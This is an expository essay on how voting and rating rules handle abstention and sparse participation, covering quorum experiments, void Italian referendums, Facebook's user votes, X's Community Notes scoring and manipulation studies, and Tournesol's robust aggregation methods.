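The researchers compared rounds without a quorum to rounds with a participation quorum of four votes or an approval quorum of three. They also tried a rejection quorum, under which a proposal fails if at least four people vote against it, even when more vote in favour.

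When a narrow majority was expected to favor change, 46% of the opponents of change voted if there was no quorum. The share was 25% with a participation quorum, 43% with an approval quorum, and 61% with a rejection quorum. The researchers used voting rates like these to calculate how often the status quo would win.

| Rule | 6 against change, 3 for | 5 against, 4 for | 4 against, 5 for | 3 against, 6 for |
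|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quorum | 89% | 66% | 34% | 11% |
| Participation quorum | 84% | 61% | 38% | 22% |
| Approval quorum | 93% | 70% | 38% | 15% |
| Rejection quorum | 96% | 81% | 52% | 20% |

The participation quorum makes the majority less likely to win in all four cases. The approval quorum raises the chances of the status quo by four points each time, a modest bias that its designers might want. The rejection quorum protects the status quo much more, but does so by giving opponents a reason to vote. A single vote matters far more in a group of nine than in a national referendum, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

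The approval quorum did reduce voting among opponents of change when they expected a clear majority. The share of them who voted fell from 66% to 58%, probably because they thought the other side would miss the threshold anyway. In an earlier experiment, published in 2016, the same researchers paid no reward for voting. Both kinds of quorum reduced turnout and made boycotts more common, though the approval quorum had smaller effects. In the later experiment, only the participation quorum significantly increased the number of students who refused to vote at any price.

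The case for approval quorums therefore depends partly on how many people vote out of duty. The 25-point reward meant that about a quarter of the students would be better off voting even if their vote didn't affect the result. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues consider this share plausible because turnout in some American local elections is below 30%, and sometimes below 20%.

Hizen (2021), in *A Referendum Experiment with Participation Quorums*, randomly divided people into a yes group and a no group and changed the quorum from round to round. Everyone voted when the quorum was small. When it was large, people who expected to be in the majority still voted, but those expecting to be in the minority tended to abstain, which left many of the referendums void. Hizen recommends either no quorum or one so low that most voters expect turnout to exceed it easily. A low quorum would still prevent a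 handful of people from deciding for everyone.

### Italy's void referendums

Italian citizens can call a referendum to repeal all or part of a law by collecting 500,000 signatures. The result counts only if a majority of the electorate votes. Articolotre's *Referendum abrogativo* (2026) confirms that this rule was still in force in November 2026 and describes abstention as a deliberate political strategy.

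The clearest illustration is the referendum of April 1999 on the electoral system. About 21.2 million people voted for the change and 2.0 million against, but turnout was 49.6%, roughly 207,000 people short of the quorum. If that many abstaining opponents had voted no instead, the proposal would have passed by about 21.2 million votes to 2.2 million.

In 2005, the Catholic Church encouraged people to abstain from a vote on embryo research and fertility treatment, and only about a quarter of the electorate took part. Governments have boycotted votes too, and Stockwell and Atikcan found six cases in Europe, three of them in Italy (1991, 2011 and 2016). Boycotts can fail, however. Turnout exceeded the quorum in 1991, although two party leaders, Bettino Craxi and Umberto Bossi, had called for a boycott, and again in 2011, in a vote on the privatisation of water services. The 2011 vote was the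 last Italian referendum to reach the quorum.

On 8 and 9 June 2025, Italians voted on four proposals about workers' rights and one to cut the residence requirement for citizenship from ten years to five. The prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, announced a boycott and visited a polling station without voting, according to the BBC's *Italian citizenship referendum void after low turnout*. Turnout was about 30%, so all five votes were void. Between 86% and 88% of voters supported the labour proposals, and 65% supported the citizenship proposal.

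Those figures come to roughly a quarter of the whole electorate for the labour proposals and a fifth for citizenship. An approval quorum of 30% would also have stopped all five, but it would have given opponents no reason to avoid the polls, so the country would have had a better measure of how many there were.

It is hard to say how much the boycott contributed. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship* lists lack of interest in the questions and in referendums generally as likely causes, sometimes reinforced by politicians' calls to abstain. Only two of the ten non-constitutional referendums in the previous thirty years had reached the quorum.

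Italy's next national referendum had no quorum because it concerned a constitutional amendment. In March 2026, 55.7% of the electorate voted on a judicial reform that would have separated the careers of judges and prosecutors, and 53.2% of those voters rejected it. In June 2022, 74% of voters had supported a repeal proposal with the same aim, but turnout was only 21%, so the vote was void. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2026 reform was much broader and opinion may have changed. Still, the 74% was a poor measure of national opinion.

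### What a rule assumes about absent voters

Redesigning the quorum cannot fully remove this uncertainty. Côrte-Real and Pereira prove that when people may abstain, no voting rule can guarantee a representative result without restrictive assumptions about what the abstainers prefer.

If 35 of 100 electors vote yes, 20 vote no and 45 do not vote, the ballots do not show what the majority wants. The proposal has 80 supporters if all 45 non-voters favour it, but 65 opponents if they all oppose it. A voting rule based only on the ballots must give the same result in both cases, so it will go against the majority in one of them. The ballots show the majority's view only when more than half of the electorate votes the same way.

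Each rule rests on an assumption about what non-voters prefer. A simple majority is representative if non-voters would split the same way as voters, or if they do not mind which side wins. If they all prefer the status quo, the representative rule is to require yes votes from more than half of the electorate.

A participation quorum treats abstention in two different ways, depending on whether turnout reaches the quorum. Suppose 100 people can vote and the quorum is 50. A proposal with 49 yes votes and no votes against fails, as if everyone who stayed at home had opposed it. A proposal with 26 yes votes and 24 no votes passes, as if the other 50 people did not matter. Côrte-Real and Pereira recommend that designers decide how to interpret abstention first and derive the rule from that. Evidence about the people who stayed at home, which the ballots alone do not provide, can inform this decision.

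### Facebook's three votes

Quorum rules also differ in what happens when turnout is too low. In Italy, the existing law stays in force, at least for a time. In Portugal, parliament legalised abortion in 2007 even though both referendums had missed the quorum. Similarly, Facebook's rules let the company decide if too few users voted.

Facebook's user votes began after users protested against new terms of service in early 2009. Facebook (2009) announced that users would vote on its new governing documents, and that the result would be binding if more than 30% of all active registered users took part. Later changes would also go to a vote if enough users commented on them.

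In April 2009, Facebook had about 200 million users, so a vote needed some 60 million participants to be binding. Just over 600,000 voted, according to Ortutay's *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (2009). ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) gives the preliminary result as 74.4% in favour of the new documents. Facebook adopted them although the vote was not binding.

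The next two votes went against the company. In June 2012, users voted on changes to the terms of service and the privacy policy. Schrage (2012) announced the vote for Facebook in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* and noted that the site had grown to more than 900 million users. The threshold was still 30%, so the number of voters required had risen to about 270 million. According to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, 297,883 of the 342,632 votes were for keeping the old documents, but turnout was below the threshold and Facebook adopted the new ones.

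In November 2012, Facebook proposed further changes, including an end to user votes. Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, explained that the number of comments triggered a vote, which had encouraged users to write many comments instead of good ones. In the last vote, which was on these changes, 589,141 of 668,872 voters wanted to keep the existing documents (Schrage, 2012, *Our Site Governance Vote*), but Facebook adopted the changes.

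| Vote | Turnout | Majority among voters | Facebook's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 0.3% | 74% for the new documents | adopted the new documents |
| June 2012 | 0.04% | 87% for the old documents | adopted the new documents |
| December 2012 | 0.07% | 88% for the old documents | adopted the new documents |

Turnout never rose much above 1% of the threshold, so no realistic campaign could have made a vote binding. Schrage stressed that Facebook had told users about the December vote by email and in their news feeds, but requiring hundreds of millions of votes on a privacy policy left the decision with Facebook in practice.

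Facebook had a reason not to treat the votes as a reliable measure of opinion, because the voters had selected themselves. By the identity that the first section applied to election polls, a correlation of only 0.02 between opposing the changes and voting could produce an 88% majority against them among voters, even if users as a whole were evenly divided. The votes therefore did not establish whether most users objected or agreed. Facebook could have asked a random sample of users.

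Letting another body decide when turnout is low can be sensible if that body has little interest of its own in the result. Gersbach and Kolleck (2026), in *Cloud Voting*, propose a constitutional rule in which turnout determines whether a panel of citizens or parliament has the final say. In their model, turnout can indicate how important an issue is and how reliable each institution is. If parliament is only slightly biased, the best rule lets parliament decide below a certain turnout and the panel decide above it. If parliament is moderately biased, the best rule may switch between the two more than once as turnout rises. Facebook's arrangement resembles the rule with a single threshold, except that the company was deciding on its own proposals.

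### Meir's case for modelling abstention

Facebook's turnout was exceptionally low, but incomplete participation is common. *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice* (Meir, 2025) criticizes voting theory because most of its results assume that everyone affected by a decision votes. Meir gives typical turnouts of 52% to 62% in US presidential elections, 30% to 80% in Swiss referendums and 1% to 14% in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Even members of Israel's parliament take part in only 53% of its votes. Meir presents these figures as illustrations, not a systematic survey, but they show that full turnout is a poor default assumption.

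Meir wants researchers to examine how each voting rule performs when some people abstain. If 60% of people support option A and 40% support B, A is certain to win as long as no more than 8% abstain, even if all the abstainers support A. If a random half of a population of one million votes, B has almost no chance. Most real cases lie between these two extremes.

Low turnout does not always change the result. Meir cites an estimate that more than 3% of company board decisions would go the other way if every member voted, but also a study of Swiss referendums which found that higher turnout would probably not have changed the outcomes. The public might still have seen the outcomes as more legitimate with higher turnout. Referendum theorists have paid more attention to abstention than Meir's general complaint implies, since the work on quorums is largely about who stays at home and why.

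Removing the reward for abstaining solves only part of the problem. Meir points out that most models predict a tiny turnout in large elections even under rules where a vote can never backfire, because one vote is very unlikely to decide the result. An approval quorum may stop opponents from staying home to defeat a proposal, but it gives people who find voting too much trouble no new reason to take part.

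One alternative is to ask a few randomly chosen people, so that each has enough influence to make voting worthwhile. If 60% of people support one of two options and three are chosen to vote, the less popular option wins about 35% of the time, but this risk falls quickly as the sample grows. Another alternative is to hold a second round when the first is nearly tied, since people may then realise that their votes matter. Voters could also delegate their votes to someone better informed. Meir suggests giving each delegate a weight equal to the square root of their number of followers, so that a delegate with 25 followers counts as 5 and one with 100 counts as 10.

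Sampling and delegation may produce a more representative result but give most people less reason to think about the question. Meir regards public engagement as a separate purpose of voting, and so would let software advise people on elections and public budgets but not vote in their place.

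## Community Notes and the note that needs more ratings

Community Notes is a programme on the social network X in which volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows the note publicly under the post only if its score is high enough. The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since launched similar programmes.

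A typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes, according to *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026). *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025. X had rated 7.9% of them helpful and 4.0% not helpful, and the other 88.1% had the status "Needs More Ratings".

Some notes have the status "Needs More Ratings" because too few people have rated them, and others because their many raters are divided along political lines. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes the status as a limbo for notes on which opposing raters reach no consensus. Despite the label, more ratings would not necessarily help those notes.

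### How X scores a note

X's main scoring program, called Core, codes the three answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. It models each rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall level of ratings, i_u is the generosity of rater u, and i_n is the helpfulness of note n. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n. Both are positions on a single scale, which usually corresponds to the political left and right. The program estimates all these values from the ratings alone.

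Suppose a note has a viewpoint of 0.4. The model expects a rater at 0.5 to rate it 0.2 higher than a neutral rater would, and a rater at −0.5 to rate it 0.2 lower. If only raters on the note's side like it, the model attributes their high ratings to shared viewpoint, so i_n stays low. It rises when raters on both sides like the note, because shared viewpoint can't explain that.

The program finds the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty weight is 0.15 for μ, i_u and i_n but 0.03 for the viewpoints, so the program attributes praise to viewpoint where it can. According to *Be Verified*, the original Birdwatch paper presents this choice as risk aversion.

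To appear publicly, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass other checks, including having at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. X recalculates the scores every hour and locks a note's status two weeks after the note is written.

### Where the ghost ratings come from

The penalty on i_n works as a soft quorum. To see why, take each rating and subtract everything the model explains without the note's helpfulness:

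adjusted rating = rating − μ − i_u − f_u × f_n

Suppose a note has k ratings, and r is the mean of the adjusted ratings. If the other values stay fixed, the program chooses the i_n that minimises

Σ(adjusted rating − i_n)² + λ × i_n²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives k × r − k × i_n = λ × i_n, so

i_n = r × k/(k + λ)

The penalty has the same effect on the note's score as adding λ people whose adjusted ratings are zero. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that λ is about 8.97. Goyal and colleagues give the same formula for the score, but point out that it is an approximation because the full calculation adjusts the note's viewpoint at the same time.

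In their calculations, Selvam and colleagues set both μ and the average rater's generosity at 0.17. For an average rater with a neutral viewpoint, an adjusted rating of zero therefore corresponds to 0.34 on the original scale, which is above "not helpful" but below "somewhat helpful".

A note therefore reaches the threshold when r × k/(k + 8.97) is at least 0.40. If r is 0.8, nine ratings are enough, because 7.2/17.97 is just over 0.40. If r is 0.5, the note needs 36, because 18/44.97 is just over 0.40.

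| Mean adjusted rating (r) | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.66 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.42 | 180 |
| 0.40 or less | no number is enough |

In the second row, every rater has average generosity and a neutral viewpoint, and all of them choose "helpful". Their adjusted ratings are 1 − 0.34 = 0.66. A mean of 0.8 requires stricter-than-average raters, or "helpful" ratings from people whose viewpoint clashes with the note's.

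The volume requirement depends on how X scales the penalty. Selvam and colleagues confirm that X multiplies the 0.15 by the average number of ratings per note across the dataset. A λ of 8.97 implies an average of about 60. If X used each note's own number of ratings instead, the formula would become i_n = r/1.15, and any note with an r of at least 0.46 would reach the threshold, however few ratings it had. Under the current method, a note needs more ratings when other notes receive more.

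### What the volume requirement costs

X publishes about one note in ten. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite an average delay of 26 hours for published notes. Delay matters because posts spread quickly. According to research cited by Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, posts receive about 50% fewer reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appears after about 48 hours.

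Laprevotte rebuilt Core and examined 529,847 waiting notes that passed all its main checks except the helpfulness threshold. For 178,783 of them, or 33.7%, r was already at least 0.40, so they would eventually qualify if later ratings resembled the earlier ones. But among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no counted rating after their first day, and 68.8% received none after three days.

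The 33.7% probably overstates how many waiting notes are good enough to publish. When a note has only a few ratings, its r can exceed 0.40 by luck, and selecting notes with a high r favors those that got there by luck.

The shortage of ratings may get worse because X has let software write notes since July 2025, while people still have to rate them. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In late 2025 X introduced a second scoring program, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after Core has evaluated them.

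### How a favourable rating can hurt a note

A note with k ratings qualifies when its adjusted ratings add up to at least 0.40 × (k + 8.97). Each new rating raises the required total by 0.40. A rating with an adjusted value between 0 and 0.40 is favourable, but it raises the note's total by less than it raises the required total.

The note with nine ratings and an r of 0.8 scores 0.401. If a tenth rater with average generosity and a neutral viewpoint finds it "somewhat helpful", the adjusted rating is 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16, and the note's score falls to 7.36/18.97, or 0.388. The note no longer qualifies, though it would have without the tenth rating. Even a "helpful" rating can disqualify the note if the rater shares its viewpoint. For example, if f_u × f_n is 0.3, the adjusted rating is 0.36 and the score falls to 0.399.

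Ranking candidates by their average score has the same weakness. Selvam and colleagues found that a "not helpful" rating can even raise a note's score. The algorithm in effect plots a note's ratings against the raters' viewpoints, fits a straight line and takes the line's height at viewpoint zero as the note's helpfulness. Suppose all the raters so far have viewpoints near −0.5 and rated the note helpful. If someone at −1 then rates it "not helpful", the line tilts upwards towards zero, and its height there can increase.

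This happens only when the existing raters are close together on one side of the scale. The model then has no ratings from the centre or the other side, so it extends the line to predict what people there would think.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes to replace the threshold with a comparison to earlier decisions. The rule divides raters into two groups according to which side of the viewpoint scale they are on, and takes four measures for each group:

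- the total strength of support for the note
- the total strength of opposition
- the number of ratings
- the number of ratings from people far from the centre

Support and opposition measure how far each rating is above or below the rater's usual rating, capped so that no single rating counts too much. One note's evidence is at least as strong as another's if the first note has no more opposition in either group and at least as much of everything else.

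The rule publishes a note if its evidence is at least as strong as that of five notes X has already published, and if no note X has rated "not helpful" has evidence at least as strong as the new note's. The new note's total support must also equal at least about eight typical ratings. The note must still meet all three conditions after one imaginary, maximally hostile rating is added to either group.

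The rule adds up support instead of averaging it, so a favourable rating can never disqualify a note. A new note still needs at least as many ratings from each side as the precedents it relies on.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes created between November 2025 and August 2026, using earlier notes as precedents. X had published 91,670 of them. The rule published 69,074 of those, or 75.4%, plus 35,945 that X had not. For notes published by both, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

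The quality check used ratings that X collects by showing notes to contributors at random. Laprevotte kept these ratings out of the test, so they provide outside evidence, much like the randomly chosen songs in the Yahoo study. The table also shows what happens if X loosens its present method enough to add a similar number of notes.

| Group of notes | Number | Share of "helpful" among random raters |
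|---|---|---|
| Published by both X and the precedent rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| Published only by X | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Added by the precedent rule | 35,945 | 85.8% |
| Added by lowering the threshold to 0.31 | 37,401 | 83.8% |
| Added by cutting the penalty to a third | 36,671 | 81.3% |

The added notes are about as good as those that only X published, but worse than X's published notes overall, which score 90.8%. Half of the added notes have at least 50 ratings, so they are not mainly notes that raters abandoned early. At 50 ratings, Core requires an r of only 0.47. The rule seems to help notes with moderate coverage more than those with very little.

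The method makes many decisions too early, since 34.1% of the notes it added before their status became final no longer met its conditions by the end of the two weeks. If X kept rechecking the added notes until then, 22,351 would remain, with a helpful share of 91.0%. Loosening the Gaussian scorer is a serious alternative. When Laprevotte compared the notes that only one of the two methods added, the Gaussian scorer's did about two percentage points better.

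The test replayed past ratings, so it could not show how people would have reacted to seeing the extra notes. It also ignored ratings from people who first took part after the test period began, because there were no estimates of their viewpoints. X would need to update those estimates regularly.

### Noise at low counts

Cutting the penalty to a third, which leaves about three ghost ratings instead of nine, produced the worst additions in the table. This result supports the current volume requirement.

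A rough calculation shows why it is risky to rely on a small number of ratings. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, 59.7% of ratings were "helpful" and 37.2% were "not helpful", which gives a standard deviation of about 0.48. The mean of five independent ratings would have a standard error of about 0.21, more than half the threshold of 0.40. The adjustments for generosity and viewpoint remove some of this noise, but they are uncertain for people who have rated few notes.

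X could also reduce the number of ratings a note needs by learning more from each one. Goyal and colleagues estimate how closely each rater's judgments track the quality of notes, after accounting for viewpoint, and give more weight to raters whose judgments track it closely. On notes with many ratings, their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy. But nobody knows the true quality of the notes, so they measured accuracy as agreement with the estimate from all the ratings.

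### Coordinated raters

A small number of ratings is also easier to fake. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, studied a two-stage attack. The attacker first has each account rate ordinary notes so that the model assigns the account a chosen viewpoint. In a simulation, 100 accounts that rated 100 notes each ended up with viewpoints spread from −0.4 to 0.4. The accounts then all rate a target note as helpful, and the model counts this as agreement between opposing sides.

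Fewer than ten such ratings would lift up to 10.7% of recent notes with below-median scores over the threshold, and up to 31.6% of all recent notes scoring below 0.40. These calculations include the nine ghost ratings, so a group of ten could still push some notes over the threshold despite them. The researchers estimated the cost of ten accounts and ten ratings at $30.50, nearly all of it for verified phone numbers.

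The estimate covers only the core model. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. As part of this research, X began comparing each note's score with a score based on ratings it requests from randomly chosen contributors, and it blocks the note if the two differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

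Attackers can also try to remove a published note. Laprevotte simulated both kinds of attack using accounts with an established rating history, first on Core alone and then on a system that publishes a note if either Core or the precedent rule accepts it.

| Hostile accounts | Waiting notes promoted: Core | With precedent rule | Published notes suppressed: Core | With precedent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
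| 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| Up to 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| Up to 20 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

Core resists promotion by a few accounts, but a single account can suppress almost a quarter of the notes Core publishes. Ghost ratings contribute to both results because they pull every good note's score down towards the threshold. The precedent rule makes suppression harder and promotion easier. With 20 accounts, the systems differ little.

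Truong and colleagues studied hostile rating on a larger scale by running X's program on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the program left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. When ratings were as sparse as those on X, it left about 40% or more unpublished, again with only honest raters. The notes in the sparse simulations also varied more in helpfulness, so missing ratings may not explain the whole difference.

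The researchers then added raters who marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 20% of raters did this to notes from one side, the program published none of that side's helpful notes, while the other side's were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to viewpoint, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. About 1.15 million people had rated a note by mid-2025, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts. The results therefore apply more to widespread hostility than to a small conspiracy.

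To screen out unreliable raters, X's program requires at least two-thirds of a person's ratings to match the final decisions. In the simulations, this worked while bad raters were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters and rated down every helpful note, they influenced the decisions so much that the filter no longer detected them.

Judging raters by their agreement with the outcome may also discourage honest disagreement. Since September 2022, contributors have been able to write notes only after their ratings have matched X's final decisions often enough. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint scale then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes. The programme opened to the wider public in the same period, so the new rule may not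 be the only cause. But the shift was larger among people who had been rating before the change than among newcomers, which suggests that some had adapted to the rule.

### What happens after publication

People can keep rating a note after it appears, and its status can change until the two weeks are over. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about health or politics, or on posts by accounts with many followers.

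Publication changes who rates a note. Immediately after display, the number of ratings rose by 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and by 17.3% for those that stayed. Most of the new ratings were favourable in both groups, but people who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed became more negative. Core attributes one-sided support largely to viewpoint, so a note can gain many favourable ratings and still lose its status.

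Chuai and colleagues recalculated the scores without the ratings that each note author's usual opponents gave after the note was published. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared, and the researchers concluded that these notes were lost more because of polarised rating than because of poor quality. The recalculation is weak evidence for that conclusion, because removing ratings that are mostly negative would raise a bad note's score too. Perhaps the early raters were unusually favourable, and the later ones corrected a premature decision.

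Decisions also depend heavily on a small number of people. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, found that 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are also the most politically one-sided. When the researchers deleted the ratings of the ten most active people and ran X's program again, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes, or 3%, lost their published status. They suggest limiting how much very active raters can contribute. But a limit would also remove ratings, leaving some notes with too few to reach the threshold.

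To make decisions more stable, X holds a successful note back for up to an hour to collect more ratings before showing it. In some cases, a published note's score must also fall below 0.39, not just 0.40, before the note disappears. This margin prevents a note from repeatedly appearing and disappearing because of tiny changes in its score, but it does little against a surge of one-sided ratings. Ratings from randomly chosen contributors, collected before and after a note appears, could show whether opinion of the note has changed or only the mix of people rating it.

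## Tournesol and a limit on what one voter can do

Tournesol is a website, run by a Swiss association, where volunteers judge which online videos algorithms should recommend widely. A contributor sees two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think more deserves to be recommended. The software converts the slider's position into a number from −1 to 1, with the middle position meaning a tie (Hoang and colleagues, *Tournesol*, 2021). It uses these numbers to estimate each contributor's score for each video, and it also computes a public score for each video.

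Coverage is very thin. The paper *Tournesol* (Beylerian, Colbois and colleagues, 2022, later updated) reports that by August 2023 over 7,000 contributors had made over 137,000 comparisons of more than 27,000 videos. The average video had appeared in about ten comparisons. The average contributor had made about 20, covering at most 40 videos, or 0.15% of the total.

### Personal scales and lone raters

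*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) studies how to combine scores when each person judges only a few items. Lê-Nguyên Hoang, a co-author, belongs to the Tournesol association. The paper describes two problems.

People use rating scales differently. For example, some scientists who review conference papers almost always recommend rejection, and others almost never do. If every reviewer read every paper, a harsh reviewer would lower all the scores alike without affecting the ranking. When each paper has only a few reviewers, whether it is accepted may depend on who they are. Reviewers also choose what they read, and some prefer papers that are easy to reject, so the missing scores are not random.

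The other problem is that when only one person has rated an item, that person alone determines its score. Defences against dishonest voters usually assume that honest voters outnumber them. Even if that is true across a website, it may be false for a video that only one person has judged.

### Lipschitz resilience

Allouah and colleagues therefore limit how far any single voter can move an item's score. A voting rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing one voter changes no item's score by more than L, whatever the other voters say. (A Lipschitz function is one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.) A group of F dishonest voters can then move a score by at most F × L. The limit applies to each item separately, so a voter who judges a thousand videos may be able to move every video's score by L.

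The mean fails this test. If nine voters give an item 0, a tenth voter can raise its mean to 5 by giving it 50, or to 100 by giving it 1,000. A scale with a fixed maximum prevents such extreme scores, but if only one voter rates an item, that voter can still put it anywhere on the scale.

The median fails too, even with many honest voters. Suppose 1,000 people give an item 0 and another 1,000 give it 10. Any number from 0 to 10 is then a median, and Allouah and colleagues choose the one closest to zero. If one more person gives the item a 10, the median jumps from 0 to 10. The jump is as large as the gap between the two camps, which can be any size, so no fixed L can limit it. Allouah and colleagues say that trimmed means, which discard the most extreme scores before averaging, fail for similar reasons.

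Statisticians usually measure robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to move the result without limit. For the mean, a single score is enough, while the median requires half the scores. Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026), in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, point out that this measure ignores manipulation that stays within bounds. In the example above, one vote decides the result even though the median has the best possible breakdown point.

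### The quadratically regularized median

The ordinary median is the number z that minimises the total distance to the voters' scores, Σ|z − θ_n|, where θ_n is the score from voter n. Allouah and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from zero and choose the z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θ_n|

The sum covers only voters who scored the item. If n voters all give it a 10, then for z between 0 and 10 the expression is z²/(2L) + n(10 − z). Its derivative, z/L − n, is zero at z = nL. If nL is more than 10, the expression keeps falling until z reaches 10 and rises after that. The score is therefore min(10, nL). With L = 1, one voter moves the score to 1 and ten voters move it to 10.

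Adding ten ghost zeros to a mean also holds down items with few ratings, but it works differently, as the table shows.

| Scores given | Mean | Mean with ten ghost zeros | Regularized median, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| five 10s | 10 | 3.3 | 5 |
| ten 10s | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| forty 10s | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| one 100 | 100 | 9.1 | 1 |

Under the regularized median, each voter pulls the result z towards their own score with a force of one, however far away that score is. The penalty pulls back with a force of z/L, and the result settles where the forces balance. Ten voters who agree can overcome this penalty completely, whereas the ghost zeros always affect the result. A voter can also offset the ghost zeros by exaggerating, since a single score of 100 has the same effect as a hundred honest 10s.

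When voters disagree, opposing votes cancel. If 1,000 people give 0 and 1,000 give 10, the regularized median is 0, and one more 10 raises it to 1, whereas an ordinary median would become 10. If 30 people give 10 and 25 give 0, the regularized median is 5. A lead of ten voters is enough to bring it to 10, whether the split is 30 to 20 or 1,010 to 1,000. With many voters, the rule therefore behaves much like an ordinary median, except that the result changes gradually where the ordinary median would jump.

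Bonnet-Weill and colleagues name two properties that any such rule lacks, exactness and equivariance. The rule is not exact because it turns a lone voter's 10 into a 1 even though nobody disagrees. Equivariance means that if everyone raises their scores by the same amount, the result rises by that amount too. The penalty prevents this because it always pulls the result towards the same fixed point. In their general version, the designer chooses this point, which need not be zero. In statistical terms, it is a prior belief about items that nobody has judged.

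### Recovering a view that everyone shares

A rule that ignored all votes would be perfectly resilient, so Allouah and colleagues also require sparse unanimity. This property covers the case where all voters hold the same view of every item, but each scores only some items and uses a personal scale, so one person's scores may be higher than another's by a fixed amount or more spread out by a fixed factor. The rule must recover the shared view, up to a choice of scale, if there is enough overlap between voters and every item has at least N₀ raters. Enough overlap means that any two voters have scored at least two of the same items, and each voter gave one of those items a higher score than the other. N₀ may depend on the shared view but not on who scored what.

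Their example has four items, whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters score the first three items, and each of their scores is one point too low. The other half score the last three, and each of their scores is double the true score plus 2. The lower rows of the table show the results when the software stretches each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1, and the results from Mehestan, the algorithm Allouah and colleagues propose, once enough people vote.

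| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared view | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Scores from the first half | −3 | −2 | 0 | blank |
| Scores from the second half | blank | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First half, rescaled | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | blank |
| Second half, rescaled | blank | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Mean of the rescaled scores | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Mehestan | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

In the shared view, the gap between items 2 and 3 is twice the gap between items 1 and 2. Averaging the rescaled scores makes it four times as large. Item 3 gets a 1 from the first half only because those voters did not score item 4.

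The distortion can be much worse. Allouah and colleagues consider a long list of items whose true scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every voter scores items 1 and 2 and one other item. A voter who scored item 3 has scores of 1, 2 and 3, which become 0, 0.5 and 1. A voter who scored item 100 has scores of 1, 2 and 100, which become 0, about 0.01 and 1. Items 3 and 100 therefore both get a 1, as does every item between them.

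Allouah and colleagues prove that other ways of rescaling each voter separately also cannot recover the shared view, provided they meet some mild conditions and a standard rule, such as the mean or the median, then combines the scores item by item. In their construction, the correlation between the result and the truth falls towards zero as the list grows, even though all the voters are honest and agree. The table contains the information needed to place item 3 far below item 100, but finding it requires comparing voters.

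### How Mehestan finds a common scale

Comparing voters lets dishonest voters influence how the software scales other people's scores. They could, for example, shrink an opponent's scale until that person seemed indifferent between all items. Mehestan, which has four steps, therefore limits each voter's influence on the scales as well as on the final scores.

1. It stretches or shrinks each voter's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
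2. It looks for a scaling factor for each voter. For every pair of items that voters n and m both scored and both told apart, it divides the gap in m's scores by the gap in n's. The average of these ratios is m's suggestion for how much to stretch n's scores, and the software combines the suggestions from all comparable voters.
3. It looks for a shift in the same way. The average difference between m's and n's stretched scores, on the items they share, is m's suggestion for how far to move n's scores up or down.
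4. It applies each voter's factor and shift, and then takes the regularized median for each item.

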